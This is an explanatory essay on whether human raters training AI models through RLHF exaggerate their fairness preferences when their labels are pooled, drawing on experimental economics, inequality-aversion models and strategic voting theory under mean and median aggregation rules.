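# Do human raters overstate their fairness preferences when their labels are pooled to train AI?

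## What does a rater's fairness label measure, and what counts as misreporting it?

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then write fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or fair, so developers adjust it using people's judgements. They show a person (a rater, or annotator) two possible outputs, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of what raters choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also train on synthetic data they generate from written specifications of how a model should behave, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central to this later stage of training.

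Some of these judgements concern fairness, on which raters will often disagree. Wojtowicz et al. (2026) point out that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person. They treat the resulting disagreements as a problem of social choice, the study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision.

Raters may also change their labels if they know the labels will be pooled. Imagine a rater who would be content with a model that keeps somewhat more than half of a sum of money for its user, but who expects the other raters to teach it to keep nearly everything. She might label in favour of strict equality, hoping that the pooled labels will produce a model close to the one she wants. Her label would then overstate how much fairness she wants from the model. To find out whether people do this, we first have to decide what a label measures and what would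 count as an honest one.

### How a choice between two outputs trains a model

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. If several of them have ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developers then use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no person has rated. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the annotators' choices themselves, but Coyne expects almost all of the same analysis to apply to them.

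*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a single label as 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 if she prefers the second. The label doesn't record her reasons or any third option she would have liked better than both. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives examples of what this leaves out, including behaviour that a person does not want by default but would accept on request.

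A common way to turn these ones and zeros into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of pairwise contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of outputs A and B. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one score is higher by 1, that output has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the choices in their data most probable.

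Suppose 100 raters compare an equal split of some money with a lopsided one, and 70 choose the equal split. The best-fitting lead for the equal split is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The calculation uses only these two counts, so a rater who loves equality and a rater who chose the equal split to offset other people's choices each add one to the 70.

If the developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, even the 70-to-30 count is lost. The model receives a single label favoring the equal split, just as it would if the vote had been 51 to 49. Coyne describes this as a choice between using a binary measure and a scalar one, such as the percentage of raters who said yes.

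Developers can also collect labels from an AI evaluator. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* defines bias in such labels as any departure from the probabilities with which humans prefer one response to another. Human labels are the standard in this definition, so if raters slant their labels in one direction, the standard shifts too and the slant does not count as bias.

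### Two games that put a price on fairness

Economists measure fairness by letting people divide real money, and two of their experiments come up constantly.

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second person, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, but most people give some away. In their review of the field, *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) put the typical average gift at around 20% of the money. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, cite a larger figure, 30.8%, from an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators who had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them the most.

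Few people give these average amounts, because gifts tend to cluster at nothing and at half. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* summarises two experiments from the 1990s. In the first, roughly 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In the second, about 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and only 20% gave something in between.

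In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it; after a rejection, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, yet responders often reject low ones, and according to Fehr and Charness they end up with about 40% of the money on average. A generous offer is hard to interpret because the proposer may want to be fair or may fear a rejection. Capraro and colleagues note that offers tend to exceed what proposers believe would be enough for acceptance, so fear cannot be the whole explanation, but a single offer doesn't show how much fear contributed. The dictator game better measures what someone wants to do with money she controls, because the recipient cannot reject the division.

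### The Fehr-Schmidt model

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula that accounts for much of this behaviour. It assumes that some people dislike inequality, in the sense that they will give up money to reduce it, and that they mind it in both directions. For two people, where x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

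The α term applies when she has less than the other person (disadvantageous inequality), and the β term applies when she has more (advantageous inequality). Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead.

Suppose a person must choose between (8, 2), where she gets 8 and a stranger gets 2, and (5, 5). The equal split has a utility of 5, with no penalty for inequality. The unequal split gives her 8 but puts her 6 ahead, so its utility is 8 − 6β. She takes the equal split only if 5 > 8 − 6β, that is, if β > 0.5.

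The threshold is 0.5 because moving from (8, 2) to (5, 5) costs her one unit for every unit the stranger gains. If it costs her c to give the other person 1, the gap between them shrinks by 1 + c, and the transfer is worth making when β(1 + c) > c, or β > c/(1 + c). An experimenter can therefore narrow down a person's β by varying c. Epper and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Measuring Hearts and Minds*, did this with a sample of American adults. Each participant faced 20 allocation tasks with seven options apiece, and the experimenters paid out one decision at random. In one task, the participant could move in steps from £5.70 for herself and £1.50 for the other person to £4.80 and £4.20. Each pound the other person gained cost her about 33 pence, which puts the threshold at 0.25. Another task started at £6.60 and £2.40 and ended at the same point, so each pound the other person gained cost her a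 pound and the threshold was 0.5. Someone who gives in the first task and refuses in the second has a β between 0.25 and 0.5.

Estimates of the average β fall below the 0.5 threshold. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis of 297 estimates from 41 articles with a mean of 0.337, or 0.387 in dictator experiments alone. The mean α was 0.434, which they write with a minus sign because their α is the weight a person puts on the other's payoff when she is behind. A person with the mean β would value (8, 2) at about 6 and choose it over the equal split. The minority of dictators who give half would need a higher β, so the average is a poor guide to any particular rater.

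We can infer α from the ultimatum game in the same way. A responder offered 2 out of 10 gets 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so she rejects if α is above one third.

When dictators divide a fixed sum and each unit they give up goes to the other person, the model predicts that they give half if their β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this, since many people give something in between, and they suggest a version in which each further unit of advantage bothers a person more than the last. A rater like that might like (6, 4) best. If she is offered only (8, 2) and (5, 5) and picks (5, 5), her label is the same as a strict egalitarian's. A label may therefore be fairer than the rater's ideal only because her ideal wasn't among the options.

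What a label measures also depends on whether the options have the same total. Both options in the example add up to 10, so the size of the total can't affect the rater's choice. Fehr and Charness describe a task in which half the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. They gave up money to help someone, which raised the total but made the outcome less equal. If a rater chose that option, it would be hard to say whether her label was fair or unfair.

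### Own choice, private label and pooled label

Three measurements of the same rater are easy to confuse. Her own choice is how she divides real money between herself and someone else, with no AI involved. A private label is a judgement used to train or steer a model on her data alone. A pooled label is combined with other raters' labels to train one model that they all share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives away 20% in a dictator game. Her labels favour giving 35% when she alone trains a model to divide the money, and 45% when her labels are pooled with other people's. Her pooled labels are 25 points fairer than her own choice, but pooling can explain at most 10 of those points, because the other 15 were already there when she trained the model alone. Comparing her own choice only with her pooled labels would not separate these two parts.

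The same logic applies to the choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5):

| Own choice | Private label | Pooled label | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | She wants the model to act as she does, and pooling makes no difference |
| (8, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | Something about labelling for a model moves her, and pooling adds nothing visible |
| (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) | Pooling moves her towards fairness, as a counterweight to selfish raters would |
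| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (8, 2) | Pooling moves her towards selfishness |

A misreport is a label that differs from what the rater wants the model to do. A label can differ from the rater's own behavior without being a misreport, so the second row of the table does not necessarily contain one. A person who keeps 8 out of 10 may sincerely want a fairer model, just as a driver who speeds may want a self-driving taxi to keep to the limit.

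For the same reason, raters have not necessarily misreported if their model divides money more evenly than people do. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* reports an estimated β of 0.67 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, against a human benchmark of 0.24. With those values in the example above, GPT-4o takes the equal split and the typical human takes the 8. This is only an illustration, because the estimates come from other games and from a utility model with an additional moral term. GPT-4o's raters may have wanted the equal split, or its higher β may come from some part of training other than their labels.

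Whether a label is a misreport also depends on what the developers asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater can have. She may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, and should then answer as they would. She may be supplying evidence, for example about what her community finds acceptable. Or she may have some authority of her own, as a representative of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A rater who is asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is in the second role. If she is asked whether most people would find (8, 2) unfair, and believes they would, she answers truthfully by marking it as unfair, even if she privately wants (8, 2). Her label could be a misreport only if she was asked what she wants the model to do.

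Small differences in wording can also matter. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between an equal allocation and an unequal one with a larger total. Calling the equal option "more fair" and the other "less fair" made people more likely to choose equality, although the money was the same. If a dictator game describes the options neutrally and the labelling task asks which output is fairer, the wording alone could make raters' labels differ from their own choices.

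A rater may also have no settled preference that could be misreported. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings concern harm, and fairness labels may be more stable. The inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so averaging over many raters would not cancel it. A similar bias in fairness labels could be mistaken for deliberate overstatement. Asking the same rater the same question more than once helps to distinguish an unstable answer from a deliberately misreported one.

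### Why the private label is the better yardstick

A gap between a rater's private and pooled labels is better evidence of misreporting than a gap between her conduct and her labels. When her labels alone train the model, she has little to gain from exaggerating, because if she wants (8, 2) and labels for (5, 5), she gets a model that plays (5, 5). Her private label is therefore a reasonable estimate of what she wants, and we can compare her pooled label with it. A gap between the two still doesn't prove misreporting, since she might exaggerate in private to look good to the researchers, or label differently in a pool because she feels less responsible for the result.

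The comparison also fails if the two models serve different people. Suppose the privately trained model will always divide 10 between the rater, as dictator, and a stranger. If her α is 0.4 and her β is 0.3, an (8, 2) split gives her a utility of 8 − 6 × 0.3 = 6.2, so she honestly labels for it. Now suppose the pooled model will divide money for everyone who helped train it, and she is as likely to be the recipient as the dictator. Under (8, 2), her utility is still 6.2 half the time, but the other half she gets 2, for a utility of 2 − 6 × 0.4 = −0.4. The average is 2.9, less than the 5 she gets from an equal split.

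She now honestly labels for (5, 5). Both of her labels are truthful, but they move from selfish in the private condition to fair in the pooled one, just as they would if she were compensating for selfish raters. In general, the lopsided rule is worth 5 − 3(α + β) to someone who may end up in either seat, which is below 5 for anyone with any aversion to inequality. A fair comparison has to keep the rater's seat, her partner, the stakes and the people the finished model will affect the same in both conditions, and change only whose labels train the model.

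## Why would expecting selfish raters lead someone to overstate fairness?

Even if an experimenter meets those conditions, so that a rater labels the same decision for the same users and only the pooling changes, the rater may still have a reason to change her label. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) give the example of office workers who share an air conditioner. If the thermostat is set to the mean of their requests, a worker who wants 22 degrees, and whose only colleague will ask for 19, can get exactly 22 by asking for 25. A rater who expects the others' labels to produce a less fair model than she wants has the same reason to overstate her preference for fairness.

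### The best report when the model takes the mean

Suppose each of n raters reports a fairness weight between 0 and 1, and the model adopts the mean. The model uses this weight to divide 10 between its user and a stranger, giving the stranger 5 times the weight. A weight of 0 produces (10, 0), a weight of 0.4 produces (8, 2), and a weight of 1 produces an equal split. Each rater has an ideal weight, t, and likes the adopted weight less the further it is from t in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

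If a rater reports x and expects the other reports to add up to S, she expects a result of (x + S)/n. Setting this equal to t and solving for x gives her best report:

x = n·t − S

If the answer is above 1, she reports 1, and if it is below 0, she reports 0. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) derives a more general version for voters with unequal weights. One example is a tax system in which each household decides whether its property taxes go to public or separate schools, so the overall division is an average of the households' choices, weighted by what they pay.

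Take five raters, one of whom has an ideal of 0.4. What she should report depends on what she expects from the other four:

| She expects each of the others to report | n·t − S | Her best report | Result | Result if she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In the top row, she wants the model to play (8, 2) but labels as if she wanted (5, 5). The stranger then gets 1.80 instead of the 1.20 her honest label would have produced. In the bottom row, she expects the other raters to be fairer than she would like, so she labels as if she wanted complete selfishness. Her ideal is the same in both rows, so whether she overstates or understates fairness depends on her beliefs about the other raters. Researchers who don't measure those beliefs can't tell which way her labels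 should move.

We can also write the formula as x = t + (n − 1)(t − a), where a is the average report she expects from the others. Her exaggeration is n − 1 times the gap between her ideal and that average, so the multiplier is 4 with five raters and 100 with 101 raters. In the pool of 101, someone whose ideal is 0.4 and who expects the others to average 0.39 would report 1, the top of the scale. In a large pool, a rater who follows the formula will nearly always report 0 or 1.

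She doesn't need to know exactly what the others will report. If her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the result and her ideal, she can replace S with the sum she expects.

### When every rater does the same

The other raters may be making the same calculation. Suppose the five have ideals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Honest reports would give a mean of 0.3. But the rater at 0.5 wants a higher result and raises her report, the rater at 0.1 lowers hers, and the others respond. They settle when the three lowest report 0 and the two highest report 1, which gives a result of 0.4. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no one can gain by changing only her own report. The rater at 0.4 has exactly the result she wants, and the other four have already moved their reports as far as they can.

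The result is above the honest mean because the two highest raters had more room to exaggerate than the three lowest. The three lowest could lower their reports by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.6, while the two highest could raise theirs by 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.1. The net increase of 0.5, divided among five raters, raises the mean by 0.1.

Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium result is unique, and that every rater whose ideal differs from it reports one end of the scale. They also show that, with five equally weighted raters, the result is the median of the five ideals and the numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Here the ordered list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, **0.4**, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8.

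The same incentive to exaggerate can also pull the result below the honest mean. If the ideals are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the honest mean is 0.7 but the equilibrium is 0.6, because the more selfish raters now have more room to exaggerate. Changing the scale can have the same effect. Suppose the raters have their original ideals but can report anything from −1 to 1, where a negative weight means that the model takes money from the stranger. The raters at 0.1 and 0.2 report −1, the other three report 1, and the result is 0.2. If the scale stops at 0.5, the result is 0.3, the same as the honest mean. Renault and Trannoy discuss a real cap of this kind in Spain, where taxpayers may direct at most 3% of their income tax to the Catholic Church.

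In the original example, three of the five raters understate fairness and only two overstate it. All five could overstate it only if some of them were wrong about what the others would report. If everyone predicted correctly, the least fair-minded rater would see that the result was above her ideal and would lower her report. Suppose instead that all five have an ideal of 0.4 and each believes that the other four will report 0.2. Then all five report 1, and they get a model that always splits equally, which none of them wanted. The next section covers the evidence on whether people underestimate each other in this way.

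### Median and majority vote

Louis and colleagues quote the statistician Francis Galton, who complained in 1907 that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". Using the median (the middle report) avoids this. With ideals of 0.1 to 0.5 and honest reports, the median is 0.3. The rater at 0.5 would like a fairer model, but the median stays at 0.3 even if she reports 1. She can move it only by reporting less than 0.3, which makes the model more selfish. Whatever the others report, she does at least as well by reporting honestly, so her expectations about them no longer matter.

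Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that a strategyproof rule, meaning one under which no one can ever gain by misreporting, must take the median of the reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. This holds for rules that ask each person only for her ideal point, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) restates the theorem with exactly n − 1 fixed ballots for n voters. The numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the shortcut above also work as fixed ballots. So when five strategic raters' reports are averaged, the result is the same as if the raters had reported honestly to one of Moulin's medians.

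The guarantee depends on single-peaked preferences, and a rater may not have them. For example, she may want an equal split but prefer that the model give nothing rather than a little, because she finds a token gift insulting. If the other reports are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.9, her honest report of 1 produces a median of 0.3, while a report of 0 brings it down to 0. But according to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), a rater can safely manipulate the median of an odd number n of reports only if she knows at least (n + 1)/2 of the others. In a pool of five, that is three of the other four.

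A strategyproof rule takes away the reason to misreport, but it gives raters far from the middle little reason to be honest. In the example, the rater at 0.5 gets the same result from any report of 0.3 or more. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had participants divide a budget among three projects using a version of the median that occasionally rewards misreporting. Only 19% of votes were honest, although about 60% would have been among the voter's best options if everyone else had voted honestly. Some participants wrote that they had tried to irritate the others. An experimenter who uses a median as a control condition should therefore expect some misreporting unrelated to counterbalancing.

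In a majority vote between two outputs, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating her preference for fairness, whether or not she expects the other raters to be selfish. Suppose the raters vote on (8, 2) against (5, 5). If she prefers (8, 2), her vote affects the outcome only when the other votes are tied or one short of a tie, and in those cases voting for (5, 5) can only hurt her.

### Exaggerating with pairwise labels

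Raters of language models rarely report a number. A rater with an ideal of (8, 2) cannot answer "0.6" when she has to pick one of two outputs. She can exaggerate only by picking the one she likes less, and she needs several comparisons to control how much she exaggerates.

Suppose she sees these five pairs: (10, 0) against (8, 2), (9, 1) against (8, 2), (8, 2) against (6, 4), (8, 2) against (5, 5), and (7, 3) against (5, 5). If she always picks the division closer to her ideal, she takes the fairer option in the first two pairs and the less fair one in the last three. If the developers set the model's fairness weight to the share of all raters' choices that went to the fairer option, her honest answers amount to a report of 0.4. She can raise this to 0.6 by picking (6, 4) over (8, 2), or to 1 by picking the fairer option in all of the last three pairs. The model's weight is again the mean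 of the raters' reports, so her incentives are the same as in the table.

No one could detect the smaller exaggeration from her answers. A rater whose true ideal is (7, 3) might give the same five answers, since (8, 2) and (6, 4) are equally far from it.

With a reward model, a rater's incentive to overstate fairness depends on how the developers use the scores. If the trained model always produces the higher-scoring of two outputs, the size of the lead doesn't matter. A single comparison then works like a majority vote, and misreporting her preference can't help her. If training moves the model further when the lead is bigger, each additional label for the equal split has some effect, and a rater can use hers to offset the selfish labels she expects from others. She may also misreport her preference in one comparison to influence the model's choices in other comparisons, because a reward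 model also scores outputs that no one has rated.

### Two groups that offset each other

Researchers have analysed strategic reporting for one well-known proposal to pool moral judgements. In the Moral Machine project, visitors to a website made 13 choices per session about which of two groups of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposes to infer a preference vector from each person's choices and then average the vectors. A preference vector is a list of numbers for how much each feature of an outcome matters to that person. The car would choose the outcome that scores highest under the average.

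Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask what this method does when people disagree. They imagine a majority and a minority, each with identical members. Only the direction of a group's vector affects how the group ranks outcomes, so we can picture each vector as an arrow of fixed length. A wider angle between the two arrows means the groups disagree more often.

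Averaging gives the minority less influence than its share of the population, even when everyone is honest. If the minority is 30% of the population and its arrow is at a right angle to the majority's, the average matches the minority's judgment in about 26% of the disputed cases. If the angle is 150 degrees, it does so in about 13%.

Strategic reports make this worse. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. A minority of 30% can turn the average by at most about 25 degrees, which it does by pointing its arrow at a right angle to the average. The majority can cancel this by shifting its own report the other way. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group randomises its report. With a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists only if the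 angle between the two groups' preferences is less than about 155 degrees. Beyond that, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other.

With fairness, a minority of fair-minded raters could overstate their preferences, a selfish majority could overstate theirs in reply, and the AI would behave just as the majority wanted. The labels would contain a lot of misreporting, and the fair-minded raters would have gained nothing. In the five-rater example, two fair-minded raters raised the result above the honest mean because the other three, who wanted to push back, were already at 0 and could go no lower. The majority in Feffer and colleagues' model has no such limit and can always turn its arrow far enough to offset the minority.

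So far each group has acted as a single player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members don't have to coordinate, since each of them will choose the same report if she knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. She still has to know what the average is and be willing to optimise a report that hardly changes it. In a plain-language summary, Feffer (2023) adds that each person can answer as many comparisons as it takes to convey her whole vector. But the actual Moral Machine data contain 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

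### Do people follow the incentive?

Several laboratory experiments have tested averaging directly. The experimenters assign each participant an ideal number and pay her more the closer the group's result comes to it. The payment gives participants an incentive to exaggerate, so these experiments show whether people notice that incentive, but not whether they would care enough about an AI model to have it.

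In Louis and colleagues' experiment, 135 students in Cyprus voted on numbers from 1 to 100 in groups of five, over up to 80 rounds. With the mean, most votes were at one end of the scale or the other. The average vote was 20 points away from the voter's ideal, compared with 12.5 points with the median. The difference was largest for the participant whose ideal was in the middle of her group. Her average distance was 17 points with the mean and less than 3 with the median. Strategic theory predicted the groups' results much better than honest voting did, though not perfectly. Participants could see the others' ideals and watch their votes change in real time, so they had everything they needed to work out their best vote.

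In part of Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, participants knew only their own ideals and saw the group's result after each round. Under the mean rule, 21% of votes were honest in the first round and 2% in the fifth. So most people misreported before they had learned anything about the others, and feedback led nearly all the rest to do the same. A rater who never sees what the pooled labels produced can't learn this way.

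In larger groups people seem to follow the incentive less closely. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, put 21 people in each group and asked them to choose numbers from 0 to 20. When participants knew how the ideals were distributed, they chose the predicted extreme 44% of the time, their true ideal 9% of the time, and some other number in the remaining choices, almost half. People whose ideals were near the ends of the scale voted strategically 58% of the time, and those near the centre only 23%. The average would usually be close to the centre, so people with central ideals had less reason to shift it. The participants were mostly economics undergraduates, and 38% had taken a course in game theory, so a typical pool of raters might vote strategically less often.

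Marchese and Montefiori (2011) note in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* that the available models make conflicting predictions about how much people will exaggerate.

I expect raters in actual AI training to exaggerate less than these students, for three reasons. The experimenters explained the rule to the students, but a rater working for an AI company may not know whether the company averages her labels, takes a majority vote or does something else. Saying that an output is fair when you think it isn't is also different from picking a number in an abstract game, and some people will dislike saying it even if it helps them. Finally, a rater whose pay doesn't depend on the finished model may not care what it does.

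A rater also gains less from exaggerating when the pool is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would pay £10 to move the model's fairness weight from 0 to 1 and values smaller changes in proportion. In a pool of five, raising her report from 0.4 to 1 moves the result by 0.12, which is worth £1.20 to her. In a pool of 10,000, it moves the result by 0.00006, which is worth less than a tenth of a penny. A single pairwise label also has less effect in a larger pool. If 70 of 100 raters choose the equal split and one more switches to it, its lead in the reward model rises from about 0.85 to 0.90. If 7,000 of 10,000 choose it, one more switch adds less than 0.0005. Under the formula, she should exaggerate more in the larger pool, but she gains so little that almost any discomfort about lying would be enough to stop her.

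A rater who counts only her own payoff would have a motive worth acting on only in a small pool, but one who cares about everyone the model will affect could have a motive to misreport even in a very large pool. If the model later divides £10 between a user and a stranger ten million times, an increase of 0.00006 in its fairness weight transfers about £3,000 to strangers in total. People sometimes give the same reason for voting in a national election.

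## Do people expect others to be more selfish than themselves?

A rater has a reason to overstate fairness only if she expects the other raters' labels to be less fair than she wants the model to be, whether or not that expectation is correct.

Psychologists and economists have often asked people how selfish they think others are. They have mostly asked about what others do with their own money and time, whereas a rater has to predict how others will label.

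### Predicting what others say and what they do

The best-known evidence that people overestimate how self-interested others are comes from experiments that Miller and Ratner published in 1998. In one of them, according to the blog Experimental History, 63% of participants were willing to give blood for free, but they guessed that only 32% of their peers would. With a $15 payment, 73% were willing, which was not a statistically significant difference.

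*Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 800 people in the US and 799 in the UK. Participants again overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, with effect sizes of 0.59 and 0.57 standard deviations. They also overestimated how much people's views on smoking policies depend on whether they smoke, with larger effects (0.75 and 0.84).

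The smoking result is closer to labelling, because a smoking policy applies to everyone, as a shared model's behaviour would. But a rater who overestimates others' self-interest won't always expect too little fairness from them. She will expect labels that let the user keep the money if she thinks the other raters picture themselves as the model's users, but labels that give too much away if she thinks they picture themselves as the strangers on the other side.

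People also tend to think they are more likely than others to treat someone fairly, according to *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?*, a press release from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes experiments he published with Epley in 2000 to test whether such people are too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves. Before a charity daffodil sale, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one. In the end, 43% did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray, 84% said they would cooperate, and participants expected 64% of others to. The actual rate was 61%.

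So these students expected others to be more selfish than themselves, by 27 points in one case and 20 in the other. But their predictions about others were close to the truth, and if anything a little generous. Most of the error was in their predictions about themselves.

This can be consistent with Miller and Ratner's finding, because they compared people's guesses with what others said they would do, while Epley and Dunning compared them with what others did. In Epley and Dunning's study, for every 83 students who predicted they would buy a daffodil, only 43 did. If the people who told Miller and Ratner they would give blood kept their word at the same rate, about 33% would give, which is almost exactly what the participants guessed. The match is partly luck, since buying a flower and giving blood are different acts. Still, someone can underestimate how generous other people say they are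 and be right about how they behave.

Labelling costs a rater no money, so in this respect a label is more like a promise than a purchase. If she predicts other raters' labels from how people behave, she may underestimate how much the labels will favour fairness. Dunning notes that people are also poor at guessing what others feel in private. Students with reservations about heavy drinking, for example, often don't realise that other students share them. A rater may likewise see that people keep most of the money in a dictator game and not realise that many of them would prefer a fairer model. She would be wrong to assume that nearly everyone else is purely selfish, because Fehr and Charness conclude that such people are a minority.

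The gap between what raters expect of themselves and of others may also depend on where they come from. Dunning describes a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca, who predicted how many sweets they and the other children would give away. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, later gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately.

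### False consensus narrows the gap

People also tend to assume that others resemble them. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. People who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Raters would then expect others' labels to reflect preferences like their own, whether selfish or fair-minded, and would see little in those labels to offset.

People's guesses about others can depend on what they would do themselves even if they think they are more generous than average. For example, someone who would give away half may expect others to give 40%, while someone who would give 20% may expect others to give 10%.

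Suppose five raters have ideal fairness weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and expect one another to label honestly. The true average is 0.3. If they are all too pessimistic by 0.1, each expects the others to average 0.2. If they also show false consensus, each rater's guess starts halfway between her own ideal and the true average, and she again subtracts 0.1.

| Rater's ideal | Expected average, pessimism only | Gap | Expected average, with false consensus | Gap |
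|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the model takes the mean, a positive gap gives the rater a reason to overstate fairness and a negative gap gives her a reason to understate it. False consensus gives the two fairest raters less reason to exaggerate. It also removes the least fair-minded rater's reason to understate fairness, because she thinks the others agree with her. The average gap is 0.1 with or without false consensus, since it depends only on how pessimistic the raters are. False consensus can therefore shrink the largest exaggerations and still leave a pool in which almost everybody overstates fairness and nobody understates it.

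The narrowing matters less in a large pool, because even half the gap can be enough to push a rater's best report to the end of the scale.

It isn't clear how strong false consensus would be among raters. *Failures in Forecasting*, an experiment on how people project their own situation onto others, cites Engelmann and Strobel (2000), who concluded that the effect disappears if people have representative information and a financial incentive. The effect could therefore persist among raters who never see anyone else's labels and earn nothing for guessing them.

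### Annotators who answered for themselves and for the average American

For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,000 people in the US, half through Amazon Mechanical Turk and half through Prolific, two websites where people do small paid tasks. Each annotator saw 20 pairs of online comments, often toxic, that were nearly the same but mentioned different social groups. One pair consisted of a question about how many Muslims live in a town and the same question about Lutherans. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair but not the other, then predicted how the average American would answer.

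Annotators' own answers usually matched the ones they expected from the average American, with match rates ranging from 73% among LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% among those over 67. This is consistent with false consensus, but many answers would have matched by chance because most favoured treating the comments alike. If, for example, 80% of the answers to each question favoured equal treatment, two unrelated answers would match at least 64% of the time. The match rates also don't show whether annotators who expected disagreement thought the average American was more or less fair than they were.

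The differences between education groups are more informative. Compared with annotators who had a university degree, those whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments and 0.72 times the odds of predicting that the average American would accept it. For annotators who hadn't finished high school, the figures were 0.56 and 0.46. Less educated annotators thus wanted more equal treatment and expected others to want it more too. All the groups were predicting the same average American's view, so accurate predictions would not have differed. False consensus would explain the difference, though annotators may also have been thinking of the people they know.

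In the paper's regression results, annotators aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger annotators of accepting different treatment themselves, but 1.27 times the odds of predicting that the average American would accept it. The older group was therefore more likely to want equal treatment and less likely to expect the average American to want it, a combination that would encourage counterbalancing. But in their discussion, Lerner and colleagues attribute this combination to the younger group, so it is unclear which group it describes. LGBTQ+ annotators' own judgements did not differ significantly from other people's, yet they had 1.25 times the odds of predicting that the average American would accept different treatment. All of these figures compare one group with another, so they don't show that any group, on average, expected others to be less fair than itself.

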